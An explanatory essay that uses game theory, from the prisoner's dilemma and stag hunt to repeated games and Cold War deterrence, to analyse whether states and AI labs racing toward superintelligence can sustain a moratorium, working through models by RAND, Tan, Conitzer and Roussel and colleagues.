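# Strategic Equilibria Among States and AI Labs as a Basis for AI Governance Policy

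## What an equilibrium is and how policy is drawn from one

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers have applied it to rivalries from price wars to nuclear arsenals, and in recent years to the development of advanced AI. Governments and the companies that build the most capable AI systems (the labs) each decide how fast to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most economically and militarily relevant tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Moving faster may bring wealth and power, but it may also leave too little time for safety work, and a catastrophe that began with one country's system could reach people in countries that had held back. The best speed for each government or lab therefore depends on how fast the others move.

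Much policy advice rests on this kind of reasoning. Some writers conclude that a country has to race because its rivals will. Others think rivals could agree to stop, or that threats of sabotage could hold them all back, or that labs will slow down only under a rule that binds them all at once. These writers use mostly the same methods but disagree about the assumptions.

### Players, moves and payoffs

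A game has players, a set of moves for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of moves. The payoff is a number for how much the player values that outcome, all things considered, so it need not match the money the player receives. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes in *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) that a rational player who cares about the other's income may cooperate where the cash amounts alone would favour defection.

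Two players each choose whether to race or restrain. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible, with some loss of safety. Restraining means holding back, through either a moratorium (a halt to the development of superintelligence, usually until developers meet stated safety conditions) or pacing (keeping development slow enough for safety work to keep up). If the players are alike, four payoffs cover every outcome. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, R is the reward for mutual restraint, T the temptation to race while the other restrains, S the "sucker" payoff for restraining alone, and P the punishment when both race. Each cell below lists the row player's payoff first.

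| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | R, R | S, T |
| **Race** | T, S | P, P |

A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. Many games have none, but they can still have a Nash equilibrium, a more general idea that the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950. A Nash equilibrium (or simply "equilibrium") is a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. In *The Nash equilibrium*, Holt and Roth (2004) test for this by asking whether any player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their choices at the same time.

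Two comparisons determine the equilibria of the table. To find its best response, a player compares R with T if the rival restrains, and S with P if the rival races. Comparing R with P shows whether the players would prefer that both restrain or both race. That preference doesn't affect which outcomes are stable, but it determines whether anyone would want a different outcome.

| Game | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Mutual restraint or mutual racing? | Equilibria |
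|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony game | Restrain (R > T) | Restrain (S > P) | Restraint (R > P) | Both restrain |
| Coordination game | Restrain (R > T) | Race (P > S) | Restraint (R > P) | Both restrain; both race |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race (T > R) | Race (P > S) | Restraint (R > P) | Both race |
| Deadlock | Race (T > R) | Race (P > S) | Racing (P > R) | Both race |
| Chicken | Race (T > R) | Restrain (S > P) | Restraint (R > P) | One races, the other restrains |

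In the prisoner's dilemma the full ordering is T > R > P > S. Racing is dominant, so both players race, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had kept silent.

A deadlock (T > P > R > S) leads to the same behaviour, but because both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. They would reject even an enforceable treaty. An observer who sees only that two countries are racing cannot tell which of these two games they are in, and therefore whether they have anything to negotiate. In a harmony game, the players need no treaty because each would hold back on its own.

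The coordination game also goes by the names stag hunt, trust game and assurance game. In Rousseau's fable, hunters catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Everyone likes stag better, but a hunter who expects the others to leave should leave too. How sure of the others does he have to be? If q is the chance that the rival restrains, restraint has the higher expected payoff when qR + (1 − q)S is greater than qT + (1 − q)P, which rearranges to

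q > (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

The Academy's illustration has two players who choose between peace and war, with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. Mutual peace is the best result for both, but choosing peace is better for a player only if they think the other is more than two-thirds likely to choose it too. The economist Thomas Schelling thought that rational players with no doubts about each other's payoffs would most plausibly settle on peace in such a game, though the Academy notes that not all game theorists agree. He also thought that a little nervousness could prevent this outcome. His example was a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fear that the other is about to.

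In chicken (T > R > S > P), mutual racing is the worst result for both players, so each wants to race if the other will yield and to yield if the other will race. In the stable outcomes, one races and the other yields. When the players have no way to settle who yields, each may in effect choose at random. With P set at zero, the Academy calculates that each races with probability (T − R) / (T − R + S). If T = 4, R = 3 and S = 1, each races half the time, and both race in one case out of four. If S rises to 2, both race in one case out of nine. The Academy concludes that improving the loser's payoff matters as much for avoiding war as containing the winner's gain.

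The same two countries can move from one row of the table to another as their beliefs change. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that face a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from racing exceeds the shared harm from a catastrophe, and a coordination game when the harm is greater.

### When the players meet again

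Racing is dominant in a prisoner's dilemma that the players face once. Rivals usually meet again, and then a player can answer today's conduct tomorrow. Suppose that after each round there is a chance d that another follows. (The arithmetic is the same if the game never ends but the players discount later payoffs by d.) One possible strategy, the grim trigger, is to restrain until the other player races and to race for ever after. Against a grim trigger, a player that always restrains expects R / (1 − d) in total. A player that races now collects T once and P in every later round, which comes to T + dP / (1 − d). Restraint pays at least as well when

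d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

For the payoffs in the Academy's example (T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0), the threshold is one half.

The threat works only if there are later rounds in which to carry it out. If both players know which round is the last, they will race in it, since nobody can punish them afterwards. Knowing that, they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they race from the first. In practice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people play long games of fixed length much as they play open-ended ones until the final few rounds.

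Cooperation is harder to sustain among more players. The Academy considers n identical firms that all charge the monopoly price. A firm that keeps to that price earns 1/n of the industry's profit in every period, while a firm that undercuts it earns almost all of the profit once and nothing afterwards. The cartel holds only if d is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.8 for five. The Academy notes that cooperation is also harder to sustain when players meet rarely, when outside events may end their dealings, and when each sees what the others did only after a delay. Abraham and colleagues observe that AGI is a one-time event whose arrival ends the game, so a racer who succeeds may never face the punishment.

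Robert Aumann, a mathematician who shared the 2005 economics prize with Schelling, proved the general result in 1959. Game theorists call it the folk theorem because several of them believed it before anyone had proved it. In an endlessly repeated game, players can sustain as an equilibrium any average payoffs that their moves can produce, provided that no player gets less than the others could force on it. In the prisoner's dilemma, these equilibria include permanent restraint, permanent racing and many patterns in between. Showing that restraint can be an equilibrium of a repeated game is therefore a fairly modest result, since many other patterns of play can be equilibria too.

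Two stricter concepts rule out some equilibria. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the players' strategies remain best replies to each other from every point the game could reach, including points that nobody expects to reach. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced this requirement in 1965. It excludes empty threats, so a state cannot deter a rival by threatening retaliation that it would have no interest in carrying out when the time came. A Markov-perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect one in which the players respond only to the current state of the game, such as how far ahead each of them is, and not to its history. This suits models of a race with a changing lead, but it also prevents players from punishing past defections, so a grim trigger cannot sustain restraint in such a model unless the modeller includes those defections in the state of the game.

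### From an equilibrium to a policy

Writers who use these games to recommend policies follow much the same route, whatever they end up recommending.

1. Name the target outcome.
2. Ask whether it is an equilibrium, by checking whether any player would gain from changing its own choice alone.
3. If it is not, change the game until it is. The analyst can alter payoffs (with fines or shared benefits), information (with inspections) or the moves available (with a ban, or with a new option such as a joint project).
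4. If it is one equilibrium among several, find a way to select it, for instance through reassurance or a date on which everyone acts together.

Ice hockey is a small example. Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* begins with a 1969 *Newsweek* report, published after a player's serious head injury, which predicted that players would not adopt helmets by individual choice. *N.H.L and fuel-economy* (Ariely, 2009) recounts that the National Hockey League allowed helmets but most players went without them, even though most said in secret ballots that the league should make them compulsory. Going without a helmet gave a player slightly better peripheral vision and made him look fearless, but these advantages helped him only while his opponents lacked them. The Taipei Times (2005) cites hockey for this reason as a case where Adam Smith's invisible hand fails.

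Here restraint means wearing a helmet, and T is the payoff to a player who goes bareheaded while everyone else wears one. The players' conduct and votes together fit the ordering T > R > P > S. The target is a league in which everyone wears a helmet, but this is not an equilibrium because any player gains by taking his off. If the league fines bareheaded players an amount f, T becomes T − f and P becomes P − f. Everyone wearing a helmet is an equilibrium once f exceeds T − R. If f also exceeds P − S, wearing a helmet is the dominant strategy and the dilemma becomes a harmony game.

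*Newsweek* also mentioned vanity and the fear of ridicule, and players fear ridicule mainly when most others go without helmets. If ridicule had been the main obstacle, R would have exceeded T, and the players would have been in a coordination game, where agreeing on a starting date might have been enough, without any fine. Almost no players wore helmets in the mid-1960s, and almost all eventually did. Wise and Scott, in *The Puck Stops Here*, consider both peer influence and league policy in explaining the change. Even when players reach the right outcome, it can remain unclear which game they were in.

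A remedy can also be too weak to change the game's incentives. Holt and Roth describe American appellate judges who tried to hire law clerks just ahead of their competitors, until they were making offers two years early based on first-year grades. The judges tried a year-long halt to hiring, which ended in September 2003. Holt and Roth predicted that this would not be enough in the long run, because it left the incentives largely unchanged. They contrast it with the clearinghouse that matches medical graduates to hospitals. Its designers made sure that applicants do best by joining and listing their true preferences, so it needs much less policing.

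In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argues that states are more likely to cooperate if, in the notation above, R or S rises, T or P falls, or each side grows more confident that the other will cooperate. Some of these changes are safer than others. Lowering P makes a breakdown more frightening, but if P falls below S, the game becomes chicken, and each side then has a reason to persuade the other that it will never back down. Raising S helps a state survive being cheated, so it can wait to see what its rival does before responding. Inspection helps in a similar way by giving early warning. Splitting one large bargain into many small ones also helps, because each side can check the other's conduct at every step and has little to lose at any of them.

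An equilibrium is a stable outcome, but it isn't necessarily a good one, as the prisoner's dilemma shows, or one that the players will reach. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, ran the first prisoner's dilemma experiment in January 1950 to show that Nash's concept might predict behaviour badly. Their players often cooperated, as have players in many experiments since. Holt and Roth report that behaviour converges quickly on the equilibrium in some games and stays persistently away from it in others. Experience often helps, but many military and political conflicts happen only once, in circumstances peculiar to their time and place, so the players have no earlier rounds to learn from. A race to superintelligence would presumably be like that. Holt and Roth do think the concept reliably identifies where cooperation will be under strain, since people may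 achieve cooperation that is not an equilibrium and still find it hard to maintain.

### The Cold War lineage

RAND took up game theory partly for its possible uses in nuclear strategy, and much of what AI researchers now borrow was developed there and in the work that followed. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling treated the superpowers as adversaries with a common interest in avoiding war. Some of his conclusions are counterintuitive. A general may be wise to burn the bridges behind his own troops, because the enemy then knows they will not retreat. Deterrence works only if a country's weapons can survive a first strike, so it is better to protect missile silos than cities. Jervis recalls that around 1960 some American analysts thought both sides would be safer if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles, which amounted to wanting a rival to have a higher S. Later in the decade,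 Aumann and two colleagues studied arms control talks as repeated games in which a country may not know what is in the other's arsenal.

Jervis's own subject was the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large also threatened every country with a coast or colonies. Two states that want only to keep what they have can therefore arm against each other, and each may read the other's alarm as proof of bad intentions. Jervis did not think reassurance was always the answer. British leaders in the 1930s were so alert to this danger that they mistook Hitler for a man with limited grievances.

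He also gives an early example of how a payoff table can mislead. A British army memorandum of 1903 considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum's author compared what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and he favoured building. He never considered the case in which neither built (R), so he could not compare it with Britain building alone (T).

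*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the stag hunt fits most of the conflicts that writers have used it to explain, and that theorists need better models of how states enforce agreements when no authority stands above them. The objection applies at least as strongly to AI, because analysts have to guess at the payoffs of a technology that nobody has built yet.

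The analyst also has to decide who the players are. In some AI models they are two states, usually with the United States and China in mind. Abraham and colleagues model states, assuming that governments guide their companies and can always speed up by shifting resources away from reducing risk. In other models the players are labs or research teams competing for the same prize, as in the first formal model of an AI race, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Models of regulation add a regulator, which typically moves first and has to anticipate the labs' best reply when it chooses its rule. A regulator can fine a lab, but no one has that kind of authority over two great powers, so any agreement between them has to be one that each will keep for its own reasons.

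## The case that racing is the only stable outcome between states

Advocates of racing doubt that the United States and China could keep such an agreement, because at least one of them would soon prefer to break it. If the advocates are right, a country that holds back loses the race without slowing it, and would do better to try to win.

### The argument from breakout

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave this argument its best-known form in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He cites the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of twenty to thirty years beat the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 soldiers, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than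 a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. He thought Western labs were well ahead at the time, but that China could catch up by building power plants and data centres faster and by stealing algorithms or finished models.

Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement to halt AI development would be unstable, like a world with no nuclear weapons, where the first country to build a few could threaten everyone else. The arms control treaties of the 1980s were much more stable because they left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built more could not escape retaliation and gained little by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win the race with a secret crash programme, and each side would fear that the other had already started one. He calls this danger "breakout".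 In the payoff table, T is then far above R, and S is far below P.

Opponents of a moratorium in Washington make a shorter version of the argument. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, answered the 2023 calls for a pause with *Stop the AI Pause*, noting that the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead in developing them. In October 2025, AEI's James Pethokoukis warned that a halt would slow innovation, strengthen bureaucrats and "hand an enormous advantage to China". *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, quotes that line as a precise statement of the prevailing logic. In May 2026, Pethokoukis's *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington* (Pethokoukis, 2026) asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company had been the one to unveil a powerful AI system in late 2022.

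By September 2026, the objection applied to actual bills. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on proposed bans on superintelligence in the United States and Britain. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposed the American bill in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026), arguing that China would not stop developing superintelligence just because the United States did, so a ban would give up the American lead without removing the risk.

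These objections conflate two claims with different consequences. The first is that the United States would be worse off stopping alone than racing alongside China (P > S). This is a good reason not to stop alone, but it is true in a coordination game as well as in a prisoner's dilemma, so it is not an argument against stopping together. The second is that China would race even if it knew the United States had stopped (T > R for China). Only the second implies that mutual restraint is unstable, and the Soviet weapons programme is evidence for it, since the Soviet Union was cheating on a treaty it had signed.

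### When racing beats restraint

The one-shot model by Abraham and colleagues at RAND gives a condition for the second claim. Two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace (restraint) and a faster one with less attention to risk (racing). Exactly one of them will develop AGI, and it gets A. The other gets B, which is smaller but still positive because that country can adopt the technology later. The first-mover advantage is A − B.

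If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of arriving first. If only one races, the slower country still arrives first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country races, both lose c, the shared catastrophic harm from misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. The table gives a country's expected payoffs, with an example in which A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3.

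| Outcome for the country | Expected payoff | If c = 10 | If c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain (R) | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| It races alone (T) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 66 | 56 |
| Both race (P) | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 40 |
| It restrains alone (S) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 34 | 24 |

Suppose the rival restrains. By racing, a country raises its chance of arriving first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) to it, and it brings on the cost c. So racing pays when

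(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If the rival races, the country can raise its chance from x to 0.5 by racing too. This gain is worth the same as before, but racing now adds no further loss, because the rival has already exposed both countries to the catastrophe. So racing is the best reply to racing, however large c is. Both countries lose c when they both race, so they always prefer mutual restraint.

That leaves two possible games. In the example, speed is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. When c is 10, a country gains 6 by racing against a restrained rival. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would get from mutual restraint. When c is 20, racing alone yields 4 less than mutual restraint, so mutual restraint is also stable and the game is a coordination game. Mutual racing is an equilibrium in both cases.

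Even the second case offers some support to advocates of racing. In this model's coordination game, a country should restrain itself only if its confidence that its rival will do the same exceeds the value of speed divided by c. With the value of speed at 16, that threshold is 80% when c is 20 and 40% when c is 40.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. If one government puts c at 10 and the other puts it at 20, the first will race whatever the second does. The second, knowing this, will race too, so one sceptical government is enough to make mutual racing the only equilibrium.

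Another assumption that favours racing is that the cost c is the same whether one country races or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer added to the danger. Suppose c is 10 for each country when one races, but 30 when both do. Each country's payoff from mutual racing is then 30, less than the 34 it would get by restraining alone, and the game becomes chicken. A government that expected its rival to race regardless would then do better to hold back, which is the opposite of what advocates of racing recommend.

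### Why fear of catastrophe might not slow a race

In the RAND model, restraint is possible if c is large enough. But Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once a race is under way, even an enormous risk to everyone may not restrain anyone.

The argument starts from the economics of waiting. A firm that can build an expensive and untested plant this year or next usually has a reason to wait, because it may learn in the meantime that the plant would fail and avoid an investment it couldn't undo. The firm gains more by waiting when the outcome is more uncertain and a mistake would be more costly. Competition reduces this gain, because a rival may take the market first. Even so, in work by the economist Helen Weeds that Tan cites, rivals facing enough uncertainty hold back together, like marathon runners who pace one another and sprint only late in the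 race.

In standard models of this kind, a firm that waits is safe from its rival's mistakes, because only the rival loses money if its plant fails. Tan argues that waiting does not protect a country from a rival's AGI in the same way.

In the model, a leader deploys AGI and a follower does not. AGI is worth V if it works as intended, and the probability π that it does rises with the time spent on safety research. The follower gets a share s of the value. Deployment reduces the leader's payoff by I, and a failure reduces each country's payoff by D.

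- Leader's payoff: (1 − s)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower's payoff: sπV − (1 − π)D

A country would rather lead than follow when the leader's payoff is larger than the follower's. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs and cancels out, so leading is better whenever V exceeds I / [(1 − 2s)π], whatever the size of D. A country that asked only whether deployment was worth its risks would need a higher V, because it would wait until the leader's payoff was above zero, which requires V to exceed [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − s)π].

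Tan calls the gap between these two thresholds the "suicide region". In a winner-take-all race (s = 0) with π = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 200, leading is better than following once V passes 12.5, but deployment is worth its risks only above 62.5. If V is 40, the leader can expect to lose 18 and the follower 40, so each country would rather be the one to deploy. A worse catastrophe widens the suicide region. Doubling D to 400 raises the upper threshold to 112.5 but leaves the lower one at 12.5.

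Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that refrains from striking first can expect to survive, so each side has more reason to wait the more destructive a war would be. Based on the model, Tan also doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but limited AI disaster, would persuade governments to stop racing. They might raise their estimates of D, but D does not affect the comparison between leading and following.

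Fear of catastrophe can speed up the race if each country trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose a country thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. It then believes that deploying first lowers the risk of catastrophe from 0.3 to 0.2, which is worth 0.1 × D. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". With D at 200, the premium is 20, twice the cost of deployment, so the country would deploy even if AGI had no value to it. The premium grows with D, so those who fear catastrophe most have the strongest reason to hurry. Both countries can reason this way, though they cannot both be the safer one. Tan finds the same logic in the reasons that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have given for competing.

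But the comparison between leading and following omits the case in which nobody deploys, as did the British memorandum on the Seistan railway. With V at 40, a country that deploys expects to lose 18, while two countries that both wait lose nothing. A government confident that its rival would wait would therefore wait too, so the game at that point is a coordination game, as in the RAND model with a large c. Tan explains that Abraham and colleagues model a choice made before the race begins, whereas Tan's model takes the rival's acceleration as given. The suicide region is a strong argument that dread alone will not stop a government that expects its rival to deploy, but the model does not settle whether governments have to expect that.

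### The argument that speed would steady relations

Aschenbrenner and Tan both regard the race as dangerous, but the political scientist Sarah Kreps questions whether it is, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks the greatest danger lies in the long period before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. She builds on Jervis's security dilemma, in which a state that cannot distinguish a defensive step from an offensive one assumes the worst. From 1945 to 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions, and they went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI progress is even harder to observe, because it takes place in code, data and private computing clusters rather than in missiles that can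 be counted.

A quicker passage through this period would leave less time for mistakes. Kreps also expects AGI to help, because governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how a blockade or sanctions might look from the other side. If rivals used broadly similar simulations, they would share at least some expectations about where a given move would lead.

In the RAND model's terms, Kreps argues that part of c is negative, because faster development would benefit both countries by increasing stability. If that benefit outweighed the other risks, both countries would be better off racing than restraining themselves, and there would be nothing to negotiate. Abraham and colleagues dismiss a negative c as implausible, but they are considering uncontrolled AGI, not the gains from clearer forecasts.

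Kreps's case depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published evaluations, the scale of training and similar signs. Yet she concedes that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress to a secretive rival puts itself at a disadvantage, and a race gives both sides more to hide. The simulations would also become available only after the dangerous period had ended.

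Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, takes the opposite view in the same volume. He thinks speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security to stay ahead. Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to right, the murky period will be short anyway, and shortening it further would achieve much less.

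### Policies for a race

Aschenbrenner mainly recommends lengthening the American lead. He argues that with a two-month lead, the United States would have no margin for safety and would rush from human-level AI to superintelligence. With a two-year lead, it could use some of that time to make sure its systems were under control, for instance by pausing for six months at a critical point. He therefore wants labs to guard their secrets far more closely and to build their largest computing clusters in the United States.

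Aschenbrenner does foresee an agreement with China, but only after the race is effectively over. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept limits on the technology. Aschenbrenner's precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which offered countries help with civilian nuclear power. The RAND model, in which the value of racing is the first-mover advantage multiplied by how much racing raises a country's chance of winning, suggests a reason for this timing. A country that can no longer win has little reason to race. It might still have a reason to attack, and he proposes the deal partly to prevent last-ditch sabotage.

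A state can also stay ahead by denying its rival what it needs. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* traces the tighter American controls on advanced chips in 2023, and a further rule in January 2025, to this reasoning. If superintelligence was only a few years away and needed the best chips, delaying China for those years would give American firms a permanent advantage. As the title implies, the policy's weak point is that it depends on superintelligence being imminent. If it isn't, a delay of a few years won't decide the race and mostly gives the rival time to develop its own chips.

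Tan argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave each side's incentives unchanged, and would change the payoffs instead. One remedy is a private liability that falls only on the country or company that deploys. It no longer cancels out, because the follower does not bear it. A liability of D would be enough to stop deployments that the leader expects to lose by, and one of 2D would make the leader count the rival's losses too. Since nobody could collect after an extinction, the deployer would have to post the money beforehand, and would forfeit it for deploying without a safety certificate. Tan admits that no company or state could post a sum on the scale of global ruin, and recommends smaller amounts as a partial deterrent.

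The other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower is sure of half the value of AGI, it gains nothing by arriving first, and the pressure to deploy early disappears. In the numerical example above, with D at 200, giving the follower a 44% share would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two countries combined. Sharing suits relations between states better than a liability does because it needs no regulator above them, but it depends on the winner keeping its promise after gaining, by hypothesis, the power to ignore everyone else. Abraham and colleagues look to changes earlier in the race, namely a shared understanding of the risks and ways for each country to check what the other is doing.

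### How small the catastrophe has to be

*The Selfish Moratorium* accepts that the prisoner's dilemma describes many arms races, but objects that the argument for racing to superintelligence rests on a hidden assumption that the technology, like a missile, threatens only the enemy. A superintelligence outside human control would also threaten its developer. Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven points out that racing is the dominant strategy only if the harm from losing control stays below the expected benefit of supremacy.

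The RAND model makes the assumption more demanding than that. Restraint becomes stable once the cost c exceeds the value of speed, even if c is less than the whole prize. In the example, the value of speed is 16, a fifth of the first-mover advantage. c is an expected cost, the added chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss. If each country would lose 800 in a catastrophe, ten times the first-mover advantage, an added risk of more than 2 percentage points is enough to end the prisoner's dilemma. A government that considers racing dominant has to believe either that the added risk is very small or that losing control would not be much worse than losing the race.

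Katzke and Futerman (2024) think a very large prize weakens the argument, because the assumptions that make racing attractive also make it extremely dangerous. Losing control of a system that could disarm a nuclear power would be terrible, and a rival that expected to be disarmed might go to war first. If A − B and c rise together, raising the stakes does not make racing more attractive. Abraham and colleagues treat A − B and c as independent, and list this among the limitations of their model.

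Aschenbrenner would reply that Washington and Beijing are unlikely to take the dangers of superintelligence seriously without also realising that being months behind might mean being behind for ever. He considers the risk large enough to justify giving up part of a hard-won lead to reduce it. But he doubts that either government could rely on the other to hold back, and a larger c does not remove that doubt. Raising c from 20 to 160 lowers the confidence each government needs in the other from 80% to 10%, but a government certain of its rival's bad faith will race at any value of c.

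## The case that mutual restraint can be stable between states

Writers who think a moratorium could last argue that, if the shared risk is severe enough, a government that expects its rival to hold back would be worse off if it cheated, which makes the race a coordination game. They mostly accept that a government will race if it is certain its rival will cheat.

### How likely doom has to be

The simplest version of the argument is in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026. Two countries each choose whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds it, nothing changes and both get 0. A country that builds it alone gets W if it keeps control of the system. With probability p it loses control, and both countries get D, a large negative number. Building alone is therefore worth (1 − p)W − p|D|. A country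 whose rival holds back will also hold back if this is below 0, which happens when

p > W / (W + |D|).

Mutual restraint is stable once p exceeds 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and once p exceeds 1% if doom is 99 times as bad.

The essay replied to Hunter Ash, who had written on social media that deterrence could not work for AGI unless the probability of doom was "well north of 50%". Ash reasoned that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building AGI and using it are the same act, so a country that held back could not retaliate against a cheat. But the formula gives 50% only when doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. The formula also doesn't depend on how badly a country would fare under its rival's AI, because it applies to a country whose rival is holding back. Ash's fear of losing to a rival is therefore a reason not to stop alone,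 but not a reason to cheat when the rival has stopped too.

The essay points out that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement with China should be feasible. But governments would have to make that agreement, and their leaders may value the outcomes differently. One reader commented that winning could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age, which would make W very large.

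The formula also assumes that a second racer adds no danger, because only the winner's system matters. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) shows how important this assumption is. In its model, two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design ever more capable successors. Starting is worth 1 to the player that starts and causes expected damage of r to both players.

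If two such processes are twice as dangerous as one, each player weighs its gain of 1 from starting against the damage r that it adds, whatever the other does. Starting is dominant if r is below 1 and holding back is dominant if r is above 1, so a coordination game never arises. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if r is between one half and 1. If a second process adds no danger, perhaps because either all such processes are fatal or none is, the game is a coordination game when r exceeds 1 and is never a prisoner's dilemma.

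Conitzer thinks the truth is probably in between. If the second process adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a prisoner's dilemma for r between two-thirds and 1 and a coordination game for r between 1 and 2. If r is above 2, each player holds back whatever the other does.

### A model of a moratorium

*The Selfish Moratorium* summarises a more detailed model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A pause in this model is a temporary halt to make the technology safe, so one of the two states still develops superintelligence in the end. The model has five variables:

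- **Capability gap (Δ):** how far the leader is ahead of the laggard in computing power, research and wealth.
- **Winner's advantage (W):** a number from 0 to 1. The winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, so W = 1 means that the winner takes all. (This is not the W of the doom formula.)
- **Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C):** what both states lose in a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
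- **Uncertainty (σ):** how loosely capability determines who wins.
- **Safety level (s):** the chance that the winner's system stays under control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when the states are level. Racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^b, where b = (1 − s)/σ. When σ is 0.1, b is 1.5, and a state that races alone from a level start wins 82% of the time. The table gives a state's expected payoffs in that case, with W = 1.

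| Outcome for the state | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause (R) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone (T) | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Both race (P) | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| It pauses alone (S) | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when C is 1 and a coordination game when C is 3. When C is 10, it is a harmony game, because pausing is better even against a rival that races.

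Two thresholds separate these cases. Let λ be a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state should pause too when C is at least

λ(1 − e^(−b))W / (1 − s) − 1.

Roussel and colleagues call this the cooperation threshold. If the rival races, the state should still pause when C is at least

λ(e^b − 1)sW / (1 − s) − 1,

which is the unilateral threshold. For two level states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.59 and 8.86. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium below 1.59, both outcomes are stable between the two thresholds, and mutual pausing is the only equilibrium above 8.86. The same three bands appear in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where the risk falls on the racer itself and the boundaries are at risks of 51.5% and 92.1%.

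A threshold of 1.59 means that losing control would have to be only about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and human extinction would presumably be much worse than that. But a pause also gives up very little in this model, since it removes all the risk and leaves each state with an even chance of a safe victory. If a moratorium lasted so long that neither state got superintelligence, mutual restraint would be worth 0 instead of 0.5. A state would then do better by racing alone as long as C was below 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, the same threshold the LessWrong formula gives for a 15% risk.

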